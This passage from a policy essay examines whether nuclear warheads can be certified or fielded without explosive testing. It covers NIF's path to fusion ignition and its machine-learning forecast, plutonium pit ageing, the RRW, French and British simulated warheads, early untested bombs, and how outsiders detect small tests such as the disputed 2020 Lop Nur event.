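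Early predictions were far too optimistic. About sixty years ago, the physicist John Nuckolls used a pencil and a one-dimensional model to estimate that 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, described this estimate at a meeting in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) gives a later prediction for NIF of 1 megajoule, or a million joules. The laboratory built a laser designed for 1.8 megajoules, which seemed to leave a large margin.

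In 2009 NIF officials confidently predicted ignition by 30 September 2012, as Science News' *Ignition Failed* recounts. Simulations had shown fusion releasing up to 100 times as much energy as the laser delivered. The laser worked as hoped, but the capsules did not ignite. By the deadline NIF had reached about one-tenth of the conditions needed, according to Nuclear News (2013), and the experts who reviewed the campaign for the Department of Energy could not predict whether its approach would ever succeed.

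The simulations had left out some important flaws and underestimated others. A review panel found in July 2012 that less of the laser's energy reached the capsule than designers expected, according to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone*. Much more of the capsule's material mixed into the fuel than the models had predicted. Even the thin membrane that held the capsule in place did serious damage.

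Clark and colleagues later calculated how much each flaw had reduced the neutron output. Their 2016 analysis is included in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiment*, a presentation by Livermore's forecasting team (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023). For one shot in March 2012, a simulation without any of the flaws gave about 80 times as many neutrons as the detectors recorded. They then added the flaws one at a time. Uneven X-rays cut the simulated output by a factor of 8, the membrane by a factor of 15, and roughness on the capsule's surface by a factor of 5. A three-dimensional simulation with all the flaws cut the output by a factor of about 50, to about 40 percent above the measurement.

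They repeated the exercise for a redesigned shot from September 2013, and the order of the effects changed. Uneven X-rays now reduced the yield by a factor of 20 and the membrane by only a factor of 5. A designer who had corrected the 2012 simulation with one general adjustment would have had little reason to expect the same adjustment to work for the 2013 shot.

The Department of Energy ran the programme, and its own reviewers wrote in 2012 that the gap between predictions and results made the codes of limited use in choosing the next experiments. A 2016 NNSA review concluded that the codes "are not capturing the necessary physics" to predict ignition with confidence, according to Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits*.

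Christopher Deeney, a senior NNSA official, told reporters that NIF's failure "doesn't give us a concern for the stockpile now" because scientists could tie the weapon codes to a large number of past nuclear tests, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*. This is a reasonable defence of the stockpile. The fusion designers had no comparable archive for NIF's capsules, so their failure doesn't show that the weapon codes are equally inaccurate for warheads close to the tested ones. But Deeney's reasoning also supports much of what Hopkins and Sharp would later argue. If the weapon codes are trustworthy because of old tests, they become less trustworthy as warheads move away from the conditions of those tests.

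### How ignition came

Over the next ten years, NIF's scientists closed the gap by firing shots, finding out what had gone wrong and changing the targets and the models. According to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), John Lindl, who reviewed the period with many colleagues, credits better diagnostics, high-resolution three-dimensional simulations, more efficient use of the X-rays, better capsules and a more energetic laser.

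In August 2021 a diamond capsule at NIF released 1.35 megajoules, about 70% of the energy the laser delivered. When the team tried to repeat the shot, they found that the design was extremely sensitive to small differences in the capsules and laser performance. For the next design they raised the laser energy from 1.9 to 2.05 megajoules and made the capsule slightly thicker so that it would tolerate more defects. On 5 December 2022 this design released 3.15 megajoules, achieving ignition ten years later than planned.

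By then some forecasters had become too pessimistic. Earlier in 2022, estimates of the laser energy needed for ignition ranged from roughly 5 to 10 megajoules, depending on the model, according to *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*. The shot that achieved ignition used less than half of the lower figure.

### The forecast before the shot

A few days before the December shot, a Livermore team gave the laboratory's leaders a machine-learning forecast. Kustowski and colleagues explain that the most important flaws are hard to observe directly, so the team had to infer them from measurements such as the number of neutrons and the temperature of the fuel.

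They began with about 30,000 simulations that varied eight inputs, including the unevenness of the X-rays and the amount of mixing. They then trained a neural network on the results to give nearly the same answers much faster. The speed mattered because the next step takes about a million calculations. In that step, the team used Bayesian statistics, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives, to find which combinations of flaws could explain the measurements from each past shot.

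The August 2021 shot and its repeats gave the researchers a spread of flaws for a single design, and they assumed the new design would have a similar spread. With perhaps two weeks to make a prediction, they could not run another 30,000 simulations, so they ran a few dozen of the new design and used them to adapt the network. They then put the whole spread of flaws through the adapted network to get a range of possible yields and the share of cases that reached ignition.

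Accounts differ on the probability they reported. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives 50.2 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the 2021 design. Kustowski and colleagues give 48 percent and 7 percent, respectively. In December 2022 the laboratory's director described the forecast as better than 50 percent, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*. The team's later paper in *Science*, *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), describes a prediction made before the experiment with a probability above 70 percent.

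Kelli Humbird, one of the scientists, said in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50 to 70 percent. The leaders who saw the forecast before the shot therefore almost certainly saw a number near 50. The higher figure may come from a better model, but the team produced it after they knew the result, so it is weaker evidence that the model can predict.

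One success is weak evidence that a 50 percent forecast was accurate. A success is only about 1.5 times as likely under a forecast of 74 percent, the figure Gizmodo gives, as under one of 50 percent. The predicted yield is more informative. The team expected two to three times the 2021 record, or about 2.7 to 4.1 megajoules, and the shot produced 3.15. Humbird said at the time that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model" and that the team hoped to test it on the next several experiments. Kustowski and colleagues later reported that further shots with the same design had validated the predictions.

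Hopkins and Sharp want this kind of record for warheads, and it shows that simulation and machine learning can contribute to one. But the forecasters also relied heavily on experiments. They had recent shots of a closely related design, including several attempts to repeat the same shot, and they could check each forecast within days. The people who assess warheads have no recent explosions to learn from or new ones to check their forecasts against.

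NIF's yields have since risen further, as figures from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) and Kustowski and colleagues show.

| Shot | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion yield (megajoules) | Yield divided by laser energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The two shots in 2025 used the same basic design and almost the same laser energy, yet the second released about 70 percent more fusion energy. The laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser pulse. Even after several ignitions, small differences that are hard to control have a large effect on the result.

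The April shot was still the record in February 2026, when NIF's director, Brunton (2026), reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that debris had damaged the laser's final optics and that the laboratory had temporarily limited the energy to 1.9 megajoules. Brunton planned to return to 2.05 megajoules from the summer of 2026. An upgrade due in 2032 would raise the limit to 2.6 megajoules, which the laboratory expects to produce yields above 30 megajoules.

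NIF has also begun to contribute directly to certification. On 1 October 2025, scientists studied how the W87-1 warhead would withstand a nearby nuclear explosion by using a 3.6-megajoule shot to expose samples of weapons-grade plutonium to a burst of neutrons. The samples came from an old warhead core and a new one.

### Is the plutonium wearing out?

Plutonium ageing is the most expensive part of the dispute over untested changes. A warhead's first stage has a plutonium core called a pit, and most pits in the stockpile are at least 30 years old, according to GAO. As the plutonium decays, radiation damages the metal from inside, although the metal partly repairs itself. The worry is a cliff of the kind QMU is meant to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that if the first stage produces too little energy, the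 second fails completely.

JASON, the group of independent scientists who reviewed QMU, concluded in 2006 that most types of first stage had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. Scientists began to see some effects of ageing after 2010. In 2019 JASON wrote a two-page letter urging the government to re-establish pit production "expeditiously" (Liang 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*). In the response that accompanies JASON's *Pit Aging* (2019), NNSA said it planned to reuse some old pits and replace others, with capacity for at least 80 new ones a year.

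Congress later asked JASON for a full study. NNSA released a summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and withheld the rest. JASON found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far do not call today's weapons into question. It defines a pit's lifetime as the age at which the loss of margin becomes unacceptable, so the lifetime varies by weapon. The summary gives no lifetime in years. NNSA's laboratories expect to update their assessments for each weapon by fiscal year 2030.

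The scientists also called some statistical analyses difficult and risky, especially those using historical data from experiments not designed to detect ageing. They wanted rigorous outside review before anyone relied on these analyses. They preferred new measurements, above all from subcritical experiments with Scorpius, a machine that will take X-ray images of plutonium under compression. They asked NNSA to carry out those experiments before 2030 if possible and by 2035 at the latest.

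NNSA is meanwhile spending heavily on new pits. The United States mass-produced them at Rocky Flats in Colorado until 1989, and Los Alamos made 31 for the W88 between 2007 and 2011. NNSA now plans to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 a year at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. That plant should be finished by September 2035 at a cost of more than $22 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. In early 2026 Trump administration officials said they were confident Los Alamos could speed up and make 100 pits by 2028.

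The Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) argues in *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* that the new summary's findings cast doubt on NNSA's repeated statements that ageing makes new pits urgent. The campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, in *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study*, dismisses the official reasons as "empty excuses" for new weapon designs. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse NNSA of cutting corners on safety to fix a problem that leading scientists say does not exist.

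If present performance is not in doubt and the changes are gradual, the critics have a strong case that ageing alone gives little reason to rush. But JASON advised NNSA to establish pit production because the country may need options if ageing becomes serious later, and it left open when that might be. A slower programme would be consistent with that advice. So would NNSA's plan if the agency justified it as insurance or by a need for new warheads, though the need for new warheads is a separate argument.

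As Hopkins and Sharp would point out, JASON's conclusion rests on measurements of materials and on simulation, because no test has exploded plutonium as old as today's. NNSA has to choose between keeping old pits, which have changed slowly, and making new ones, which may differ from the originals in ways that no nuclear test has checked either.

### The 2025 instruction to test

On 29 October 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, is responsible for nuclear explosions. The post followed Russian announcements about two delivery systems, the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon underwater drone, so Trump could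 have meant missile flights, but the United States already conducts those regularly.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that resuming nuclear testing was a responsible way to make sure the arsenal worked. Vice President JD Vance said that "sometimes you've got to test it", and added that the arsenal was known to work. Neither cited a fault that required a test. On 2 November Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions" and would check the other parts of a weapon.

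Experts interviewed for *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) thought explosive tests would be unnecessary and expensive. They expected other countries to respond with their own tests, which would help those countries catch up and give them a new means of intimidation. The test record supports this view, because the United States has carried out about half of all nuclear tests and so has the least to gain from another. A rival with fewer past results could learn more from each new explosion, particularly if it wanted to develop a new design.

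Hopkins and Sharp were writing about confidence in American warheads, not about what rivals might gain, so this doesn't refute them. But it strengthens the case against their remedy. A single explosion would provide evidence about one warhead of one type, and a record of successful predictions would take a series of tests. The longer the series went on, the more time other governments would have to run their own.

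By early December 2026, more than a year after the instruction, the United States had still not exploded a nuclear device. By then the administration had shifted its case away from the question Hopkins and Sharp raised and towards what other countries might be doing, especially the suspected Chinese tests that Yeaw, the State Department official, had cited.

### Failures that the model leaves out

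In its 2009 review of QMU, the National Research Council said that an ideal assessment would identify every way the weapon could fail and account for how one failure affects another. Assessors cannot calculate whether their list of failures is complete. At NIF, a simulation that left out the membrane could not show it spoiling the implosion, however fast the computer was. The scientists learned how much the membrane mattered because real shots kept falling short.

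Matching old test data can hide a gap in a model, because two errors may cancel each other out until the design changes. This problem also applies to missiles and other weapons developed from simulations and past trials. Agreement with the old results is evidence that the model can handle the failures that occurred in those trials, but it can't rule out other failures.

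## Can a country field a nuclear weapon it has never exploded?

A country can field an untested nuclear weapon, and the United States did so with the first one it used in war. How much the makers can know about such a weapon depends on what they have exploded before. The easiest case is keeping a tested design in service, as the US laboratories have done since 1992, because the design has worked and assessors only have to judge what has changed. Designers of a new weapon can compare it with older ones if they have records of past tests, which a country building its first weapon lacks.

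People often use evidence from one of these cases to argue about another. The success of stockpile stewardship doesn't show that a newcomer with a fast computer could skip testing, and the Hiroshima bomb doesn't show that the United States could certify any new warhead it wanted.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The best-documented attempt to certify a new design without a test was the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW), which began with money that nobody had requested. Congress gave NNSA $9 million to start the program in fiscal year 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*.

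NNSA came to argue that a new design would be easier to certify than the old ones, which were drifting away from their tested versions as engineers replaced parts. The old designs could tolerate little change. Linton Brooks, who then ran NNSA, said that the designers had put them "very close to performance cliffs". The designers had wanted the highest yield for the least weight. That mattered less after the Cold War, so a new warhead could give up some of that efficiency for wider margins.

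Critics thought the existing programme could maintain the old warheads indefinitely. They also thought an untested replacement would make a return to testing more likely, because someone would eventually want to know whether it worked, and they pointed out that the armed forces had no requirement for a new weapon. A third group distrusted both the old warheads and the new one over the long term and wanted to resume testing. A fourth group expected either approach to work.

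The RRW was not entirely new, since its nuclear components had been through explosive tests in earlier years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution*. This was possible because the laboratories had tested many more designs than they fielded. The National Academies' 2002 study *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations* found that only a small fraction of the tested warhead designs were identical to designs that entered the stockpile, and designers can still draw on the rest.

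It was less clear whether anyone could certify the complete warhead. Congress asked JASON to examine the idea, and in August 2007 JASON's scientists wrote that "certification is not yet assured", the Arms Control Association reported. They wanted a better physical understanding of how the new system would work and were concerned about a plan to make a stolen bomb useless to terrorists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work*. The Federation of American Scientists took this to mean that certification was possible but that NNSA had not yet achieved it.

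Congress had mostly lost patience by then. The House voted in June 2007 to remove all funding for the RRW, and NNSA received none of the $88.8 million it had requested for fiscal year 2008. The Obama administration cancelled the programme in its 2010 budget. We can therefore learn little from the RRW about whether certification would have succeeded, because politicians stopped the programme before the laboratories had finished making their case.

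### How close is close enough?

In 2009 the National Research Council published a review of QMU, the laboratories' method of weighing margins against uncertainties. Its chapter on the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW), *QMU and the RRW Program*, concluded that laboratories could in principle certify a new design without a nuclear test, provided the design was "close" to ones that had exploded successfully.

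The easiest weapon to field without a test would be one nearly identical to a heavy bomb such as the B83. Missile warheads are harder because their ratios of margin to uncertainty are smaller. Livermore based its design for the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) on tested designs and increased the margin while trying to limit the uncertainties. The council thought designers should aim for ratios above about 3, well above the minimum of 1.

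The laboratories had no agreed way of measuring closeness. The size of a change isn't enough, because a small step towards a cliff can be worse than a larger step away from it. A change can also move a warhead away from one cliff and towards another, for instance by making it more likely to work in use but less safe in an accident. The council preferred a design that lay between two tested ones, so that designers could interpolate. It also suggested checking any proposed measure against past warheads that had developed problems, to see whether it would have given a warning.

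This would be a good test of the measure because designers already know how those cases turned out. It would not remove the need for judgment, and the council didn't expect it to.

The council also criticized the experiments planned for the RRW because there were few of them and the schedule assumed that nearly all would succeed. One unexpected result in a major hydrodynamic test could have delayed the project substantially. The council proposed that designers run an experiment they expected to fail and check that it did. It also wanted reviewers from outside the project, such as retired designers and perhaps British experts, to examine the warhead with their own codes.

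The 2002 study had been stricter. Its panel did not believe that the United States should add new designs to the stockpile without testing, and accepted this limit as a consequence of the test ban. It did not object to putting tested nuclear packages in new delivery systems. The two positions are closer than they look, because a design that met the council's 2009 standard would have to resemble a tested one so strongly that calling it new would be partly subjective.

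### France's last tests and first simulated warheads

France has gone further than the United States did with the RRW and put two such warheads into service. It was also either lucky or far-sighted in what it did just before it stopped testing.

In 1991 the military branch of the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, began preparing for a limit on tests. Its designers worked on "robust charges," meant to be insensitive to small manufacturing differences and to physics that their models represented poorly. Roger Baleras, who led the branch, got permission to check the principle in real explosions. President Chirac ordered a last series of tests in 1995 and 1996, which the designers used to validate the robust charge and collect measurements for their codes. The CEA recounts this history with some pride in *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016).

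France then designed one warhead for its aircraft and another for its submarines without further tests. The CEA built what it calls a guarantee standard, which consists of a chain of codes, the input data and the instructions for using them. Over 20 years, it replaced this standard with more precise versions. The programme cost about €7 billion. An official involved in supplying the warheads told a National Assembly hearing that the armed forces had their full allotment of submarine warheads by mid-2018.

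French officials say that simulation guarantees the reliability and safety of these weapons, but they do not say it could do so for every weapon. CEA's *La mise en œuvre du TICE par la France* (2026) quotes a 2008 government White Paper, according to which the simulation programme is meant to let France adapt its existing families of nuclear weapons as they age and as enemy defences and technology change, not to develop new ones.

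France also relies heavily on its old tests. The CEA says that only past nuclear tests can check all the equations at once, which no laboratory experiment can do, and it therefore calls their results irreplaceable. The Laser Mégajoule, France's counterpart to NIF, ran its first weapons experiments in October 2014, about five years after the aircraft warhead entered service, although a four-beam prototype of the laser had already contributed measurements.

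The French warheads are good evidence that a country can field a new design after it stops testing, if it has already tested the main idea. The evidence that they would work comes mostly from the CEA, which designed them, and no outsider can check it. The CEA also acknowledges that its older designers earned their authority by getting several tests right, while their successors have to qualify through laboratory experiments that each resemble only one phase of the explosion.

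### The warheads now in development

The United States is trying again with the W93, a warhead for submarine missiles. It entered engineering and manufacturing development in 2026, and Seapower's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026) calls it the first new American warhead programme in nearly four decades. Los Alamos expects it to go to sea from the mid-2030s (Spivey, *Full ahead for the W93*, 2025).

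The Department of Energy (2024) defines a "warhead acquisition" as a warhead that meets a need no existing warhead can meet, but is based on previously tested designs and components and needs no further explosive testing.

Public descriptions of the W93 differ on how closely it will follow a tested design. The Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 26 No. 42* reports that it will use a nuclear explosive package that the government tested at full yield before 1992. An NNSA fact sheet (2023) says only that all the key nuclear components "will be based on" designs that are deployed or were tested. Los Alamos adds that those components will be updated with modern manufacturing and advanced materials. If the whole package has been tested, the W93 is close to the first case, a tested design in a new shell. If engineers are combining parts from different tests, or changing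 them a good deal, they face the same problem as with the RRW, which is whether the new design is close enough to the tested ones.

Many experts have said that a warhead with new nuclear components would need an underground test, according to Physics Today's *Take your pick a new warhead or a new program of record*. This is consistent with the official position that the W93 will have no new nuclear components. The dispute is over how much a component can change before it counts as new, and outsiders can't settle it from what the government has published.

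Britain's Astraea will be the first British warhead to enter service without live nuclear testing, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms new Astraea nuclear warhead progressing*. Britain is developing it alongside the American W93, and both will use the same new re-entry body, the cone that protects the warhead on its way down. British designers will rely on simulation, supercomputers and lasers (Breaking Defense, *United Kingdom reveals sovereign nuclear warhead name Astraea*, 2024). Their own archive of test data is small, but they work closely with American designers, who have the largest in the world.

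Less is public about the weapon that may follow. In November 2026 a Senate committee's draft spending bill included about $77 million for a bomb called the B94. Trevithick (2026), in *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades*, thinks it is probably a planned weapon for destroying deeply buried targets. The committee gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell how close the B94 is to a tested design.

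NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, wants to go beyond the current programme. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) argues that being able to field "bespoke" nuclear weapons quickly would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with novel ones. American designers have data from more than a thousand tests, which gives them plenty of room to vary their designs. But the more closely they tailor a weapon to a new purpose, the more likely it is to fall outside the range of designs that those tests covered.

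### First weapons

The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without ever having exploded one of that design. The bomb it tested in New Mexico in July 1945 had a different design, which it later used on Nagasaki. The Hiroshima bomb's designers had no archive of earlier nuclear tests to draw on, but they predicted its yield to within a factor of two, which the National Research Council considered remarkable in the circumstances. A modern military would not accept an error that large.

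A simple, heavy design needs less testing than a compact one because it leaves more room for error. The Hiroshima bomb is therefore a poor precedent for a modern missile warhead.

South Africa, the only country known to have built a secret nuclear arsenal and then given it up, also chose a simple design. After foreign governments discovered its test site in 1977, it carried on without a test site. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, a single laboratory experiment in the late 1970s seems to have satisfied the scientists that the device would behave as they had calculated. They apparently saw no need to repeat it because the basic design stayed the same.

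South Africa built five complete weapons, not the six usually counted, according to Kelley's *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020). The sixth was a demonstration device that could only have been used in an underground test, and a seventh was never finished. Kelley was the only member of the international inspection team with clearance to examine the designs. He found that the programme had produced prototypes in 1979 and 1982, but that a serious safety defect in the mechanical design left it without a usable weapon until 1988.

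A nuclear test might not have exposed that defect sooner, since a device can explode properly and still be dangerous to handle. The delay shows that a country can still be years from a usable weapon after it has a design it trusts.

The South African government could accept doubts about the bombs' performance because it had an unusual plan for using them. If the country came under threat, the government would first tell Western powers privately that it had the bombs, hoping they would come to its aid. If that failed, it might reveal the bombs publicly, perhaps with an underground test, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The military requirements didn't specify a yield. The plan required that the bombs be believable and that one explode if the government decided on a demonstration.

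In the 1980s South African engineers also began work on a more advanced weapon, but the government ended the whole programme before they built one. Their record therefore supports the claim that a newcomer can build a simple bomb without a test, but it doesn't show whether they could have done the same with a harder design.

Israel may be the more important example, but it is much harder to use as evidence. It has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though outside analysts generally estimate that it has around 90. It has never openly tested one. If it has never tested one secretly either, then a country can build a substantial arsenal, probably including missile warheads, without a nuclear test of its own.

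The doubt comes from a double flash that a US satellite recorded over the South Atlantic in September 1979. South Africa was the first suspect. According to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, Waldo Stumpf, who ran the country's atomic energy corporation, later replied that South Africa had no complete device containing enriched uranium until that November. The Nuclear Museum cites the same shortage of uranium as evidence of Israeli involvement, and thinks the flash was most likely a joint test by the two countries. The Institute for Science and International Security found little sign that Israel had helped design South Africa's bombs, which gives little support to the idea of a joint test but doesn't rule it out.

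Israeli designers would have learned a lot from one test, but it would not have given them an archive of test data. Some historians also believe that Israeli scientists saw data from early French tests. Until more documents appear, Israel is a possible but unproven example of a country with a sophisticated, untested arsenal.

### The argument over supercomputers

In the 1990s American officials setting export rules for fast computers had to decide how much these machines would help a country that had no test data. From 1996 civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, could buy American machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without a licence. The limit for military and nuclear buyers was 2,000 MTOPS.

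The government had based those limits partly on a Stanford University study, which found that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widely available to control. In early 1997 it emerged that a Russian weapons laboratory had bought American computers without a licence. Late that year Congress required exporters to give notice before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries on the list. In 1998 GAO complained that the Stanford study had not examined what countries of concern could do with such machines.

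In June 1998 the Department of Energy finished a study of how much fast computers help countries develop nuclear weapons, and GAO summarised it a few months later. The study concluded that the benefit depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether the country had good test data for it. China stood to gain the most, especially under a test ban, because it had a test record and wanted more advanced warheads. India and Pakistan could make better use of such computers than before because they had collected data from their tests in May 1998.

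A newcomer needs a supercomputer for a compact design but not for a simple one, and it has no explosions against which to check the computer's results. The 2002 National Academies study described the codes and computers used to design the weapons in the US stockpile as "often primitive by modern standards", and the designers made up for this with tests.

The export limits became outdated almost immediately. By 2002 the government had raised the threshold for the same group of countries to 190,000 MTOPS, and an ordinary laptop now exceeds the 1996 limits many times over. The computers France had while developing its aircraft warhead give a better idea of what computing power has become cheap. The CEA's 2001 machine performed 5 trillion operations a second, and its 2005 successor performed 50 trillion. A single processor of the kind used in AI data centres can now do tens of trillions of high-precision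 calculations a second and costs tens of thousands of dollars.

Controls on computing speed therefore can't keep a determined government from doing calculations on the scale of the early 2000s. Countries new to weapons design can use this computing power to try thousands of variations of a design, see which results depend on poorly known numbers, and choose a version that is less sensitive to them. International inspectors have reported that Iran modelled nuclear explosions in the past. A country in that position could learn more from such work today than it could 20 years ago.

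The department's other conclusion, about test data, has held up much better. With a faster computer, designers can see how results vary within a model, but they can't discover a kind of failure that the model leaves out. The physicists at NIF had some of the fastest computers in the world and still needed years of experiments to find out why their capsules were performing poorly. A first-time bomb maker has to guess how large such errors are and leave enough margin to cover them.

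### What the makers give up

That margin usually makes a weapon heavier or less efficient. France and the designers of the RRW chose it even though they had archives to help them. A newcomer needs more margin, and may end up with a bomb that only an aircraft or a large missile can carry.

The alternative is to accept more doubt. How much doubt a government will tolerate depends on what it wants the weapon for. A government that hopes to deter an invasion can manage with a bomb that will probably work, since the invader can't be sure it won't. A commander planning to destroy a particular missile silo needs to know the yield fairly closely, and needs most of the warheads to achieve it.

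John Hopkins and David Sharp, the former Los Alamos physicists, would reject much of the case for new untested designs. If nobody can validate predictions about an old warhead that has changed slightly, it is hard to see how anyone could validate them for a new one. NNSA and the CEA answer that a new warhead can have wider margins than an old one, so designers can predict its performance less precisely. I find this persuasive for designs close to those in the test archive, and the National Research Council's conditions roughly define how close they have to be.

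The argument does not help a country without an archive of past tests, because it has no tested designs to stay close to. No country is publicly known to have fielded a compact warhead as its first weapon without testing it, and Israel is the only serious candidate for having done so.

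## What can outsiders see when nuclear work stops short of a full explosion?

A country that builds a bomb without exploding one still has to experiment and calculate. Foreign governments can look for that work, but it is much harder to detect than a full explosion. A very small nuclear test may cause only a faint tremor, a hydrodynamic test releases no nuclear energy, and a computer simulation may leave no trace outside the building where it runs.

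### The disputed explosion at Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first time the US had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test-ban treaty. DiNanno also said China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to conceal its testing. Decoupling means setting off a device inside a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal.

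China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. DiNanno had made that reply easier by mentioning President Trump's announcement about testing just before he discussed China.

The CTBTO, which runs the monitoring network, said in a statement dated the day of the speech that its stations had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion (quoted in JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, 2026). On 17 February Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state, gave an exact time and a magnitude of about 2.75. The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. This is consistent with its earlier statement, because a station can record a tremor without showing what caused it. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about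 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level.

Yeaw said that the signal matched neither mining nor an earthquake and that further analysis had made him more confident it was "a singular explosion", according to Arise News' *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a wave pattern that can indicate an explosion. But earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS, a Washington think tank, examined satellite images of the test site in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* and found nothing conclusive either way.

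At a known test site, analysts can sometimes detect explosions much smaller than 500 tonnes by comparing a new signal with recordings of old explosions. Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Livermore's Center for Global Security Research wrote in 2020 that such comparisons might reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less. Lop Nur is a known test site, and stations did detect the tremor, but analysts have no way to establish its cause. On-site inspectors might be able to do so once the treaty is in force.

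American officials may have unpublished intelligence, but the public evidence shows only that China could have tested a device that day.

The size of the explosion would also matter. According to a 2012 National Academies report, which Liang cites, the smallest nuclear explosions would help mainly with safety tests, simple devices and some questions about the codes, while larger ones, still below a kiloton, could help a country improve its weapon designs. The alleged preparations for tests in the hundreds of tons are therefore the more serious charge.

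The United States has since tried to get better at recognising decoupled explosions. On 30 September 2026, according to NNSA (2026), researchers set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a tunnel at the Nevada test site. They recorded the blast with seismometers, electromagnetic sensors, air samplers and sensors for very low-frequency sound, and will use the measurements to validate their models and refine their detection algorithms. Better algorithms may help with the next ambiguous signal. Analysts could also apply them to the 2020 recordings, but would still have data only from the stations operating then. The experiment was itself an underground blast at a nuclear test site, and foreign analysts could not be certain that the explosives were chemical.

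### Why explosives tests attract little attention

Hydrodynamic tests are smaller still. *High-Explosives Testing in Nuclear Weapons Programmes* (Bergner and Laderman, 2026) describes a large American facility for explosives experiments that can take charges of over a ton. That is hundreds of times less than the 500 tonnes at which the global network can identify a nuclear explosion. Scientists can also carry out some tests in a steel chamber indoors, where satellites can see only the building's roof.

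Even a test in the open looks much like other work, because miners, oil companies and demolition crews all use high explosives. Armies also use them in shells and armour-piercing weapons, and rocket engineers use them to separate stages. Bergner and Laderman found no feature in open sources that consistently distinguishes a nuclear explosives site from a conventional one. Analysts usually rely on context, such as a known nuclear facility nearby or unusually heavy security. A large X-ray machine for photographing an explosion would be a stronger clue, but it may not be visible from above.

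Purchases can provide evidence that the pictures don't. Many governments require a licence to export very fast cameras and X-ray machines of this kind, because both weapons designers and civilian laboratories want them. A country that keeps trying to buy the best models may therefore reveal that it is working on weapons.

A single purchase proves little, though. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects nuclear sites, once asked Iran about its enquiry for a high-speed camera. Iran confirmed the enquiry but said that the camera was for a conventional purpose and that it had never bought one. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) records this answer and notes that the agency had received no new information on procurement since 2011.

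### Iran's implosion tests

Iran is the best-documented case of outsiders catching a country doing nuclear work short of a full explosion, and it took them more than twenty years to describe the individual tests. In November 2024 the IAEA's board asked for a full account of undeclared nuclear material in Iran, and the resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), appeared on 31 May.

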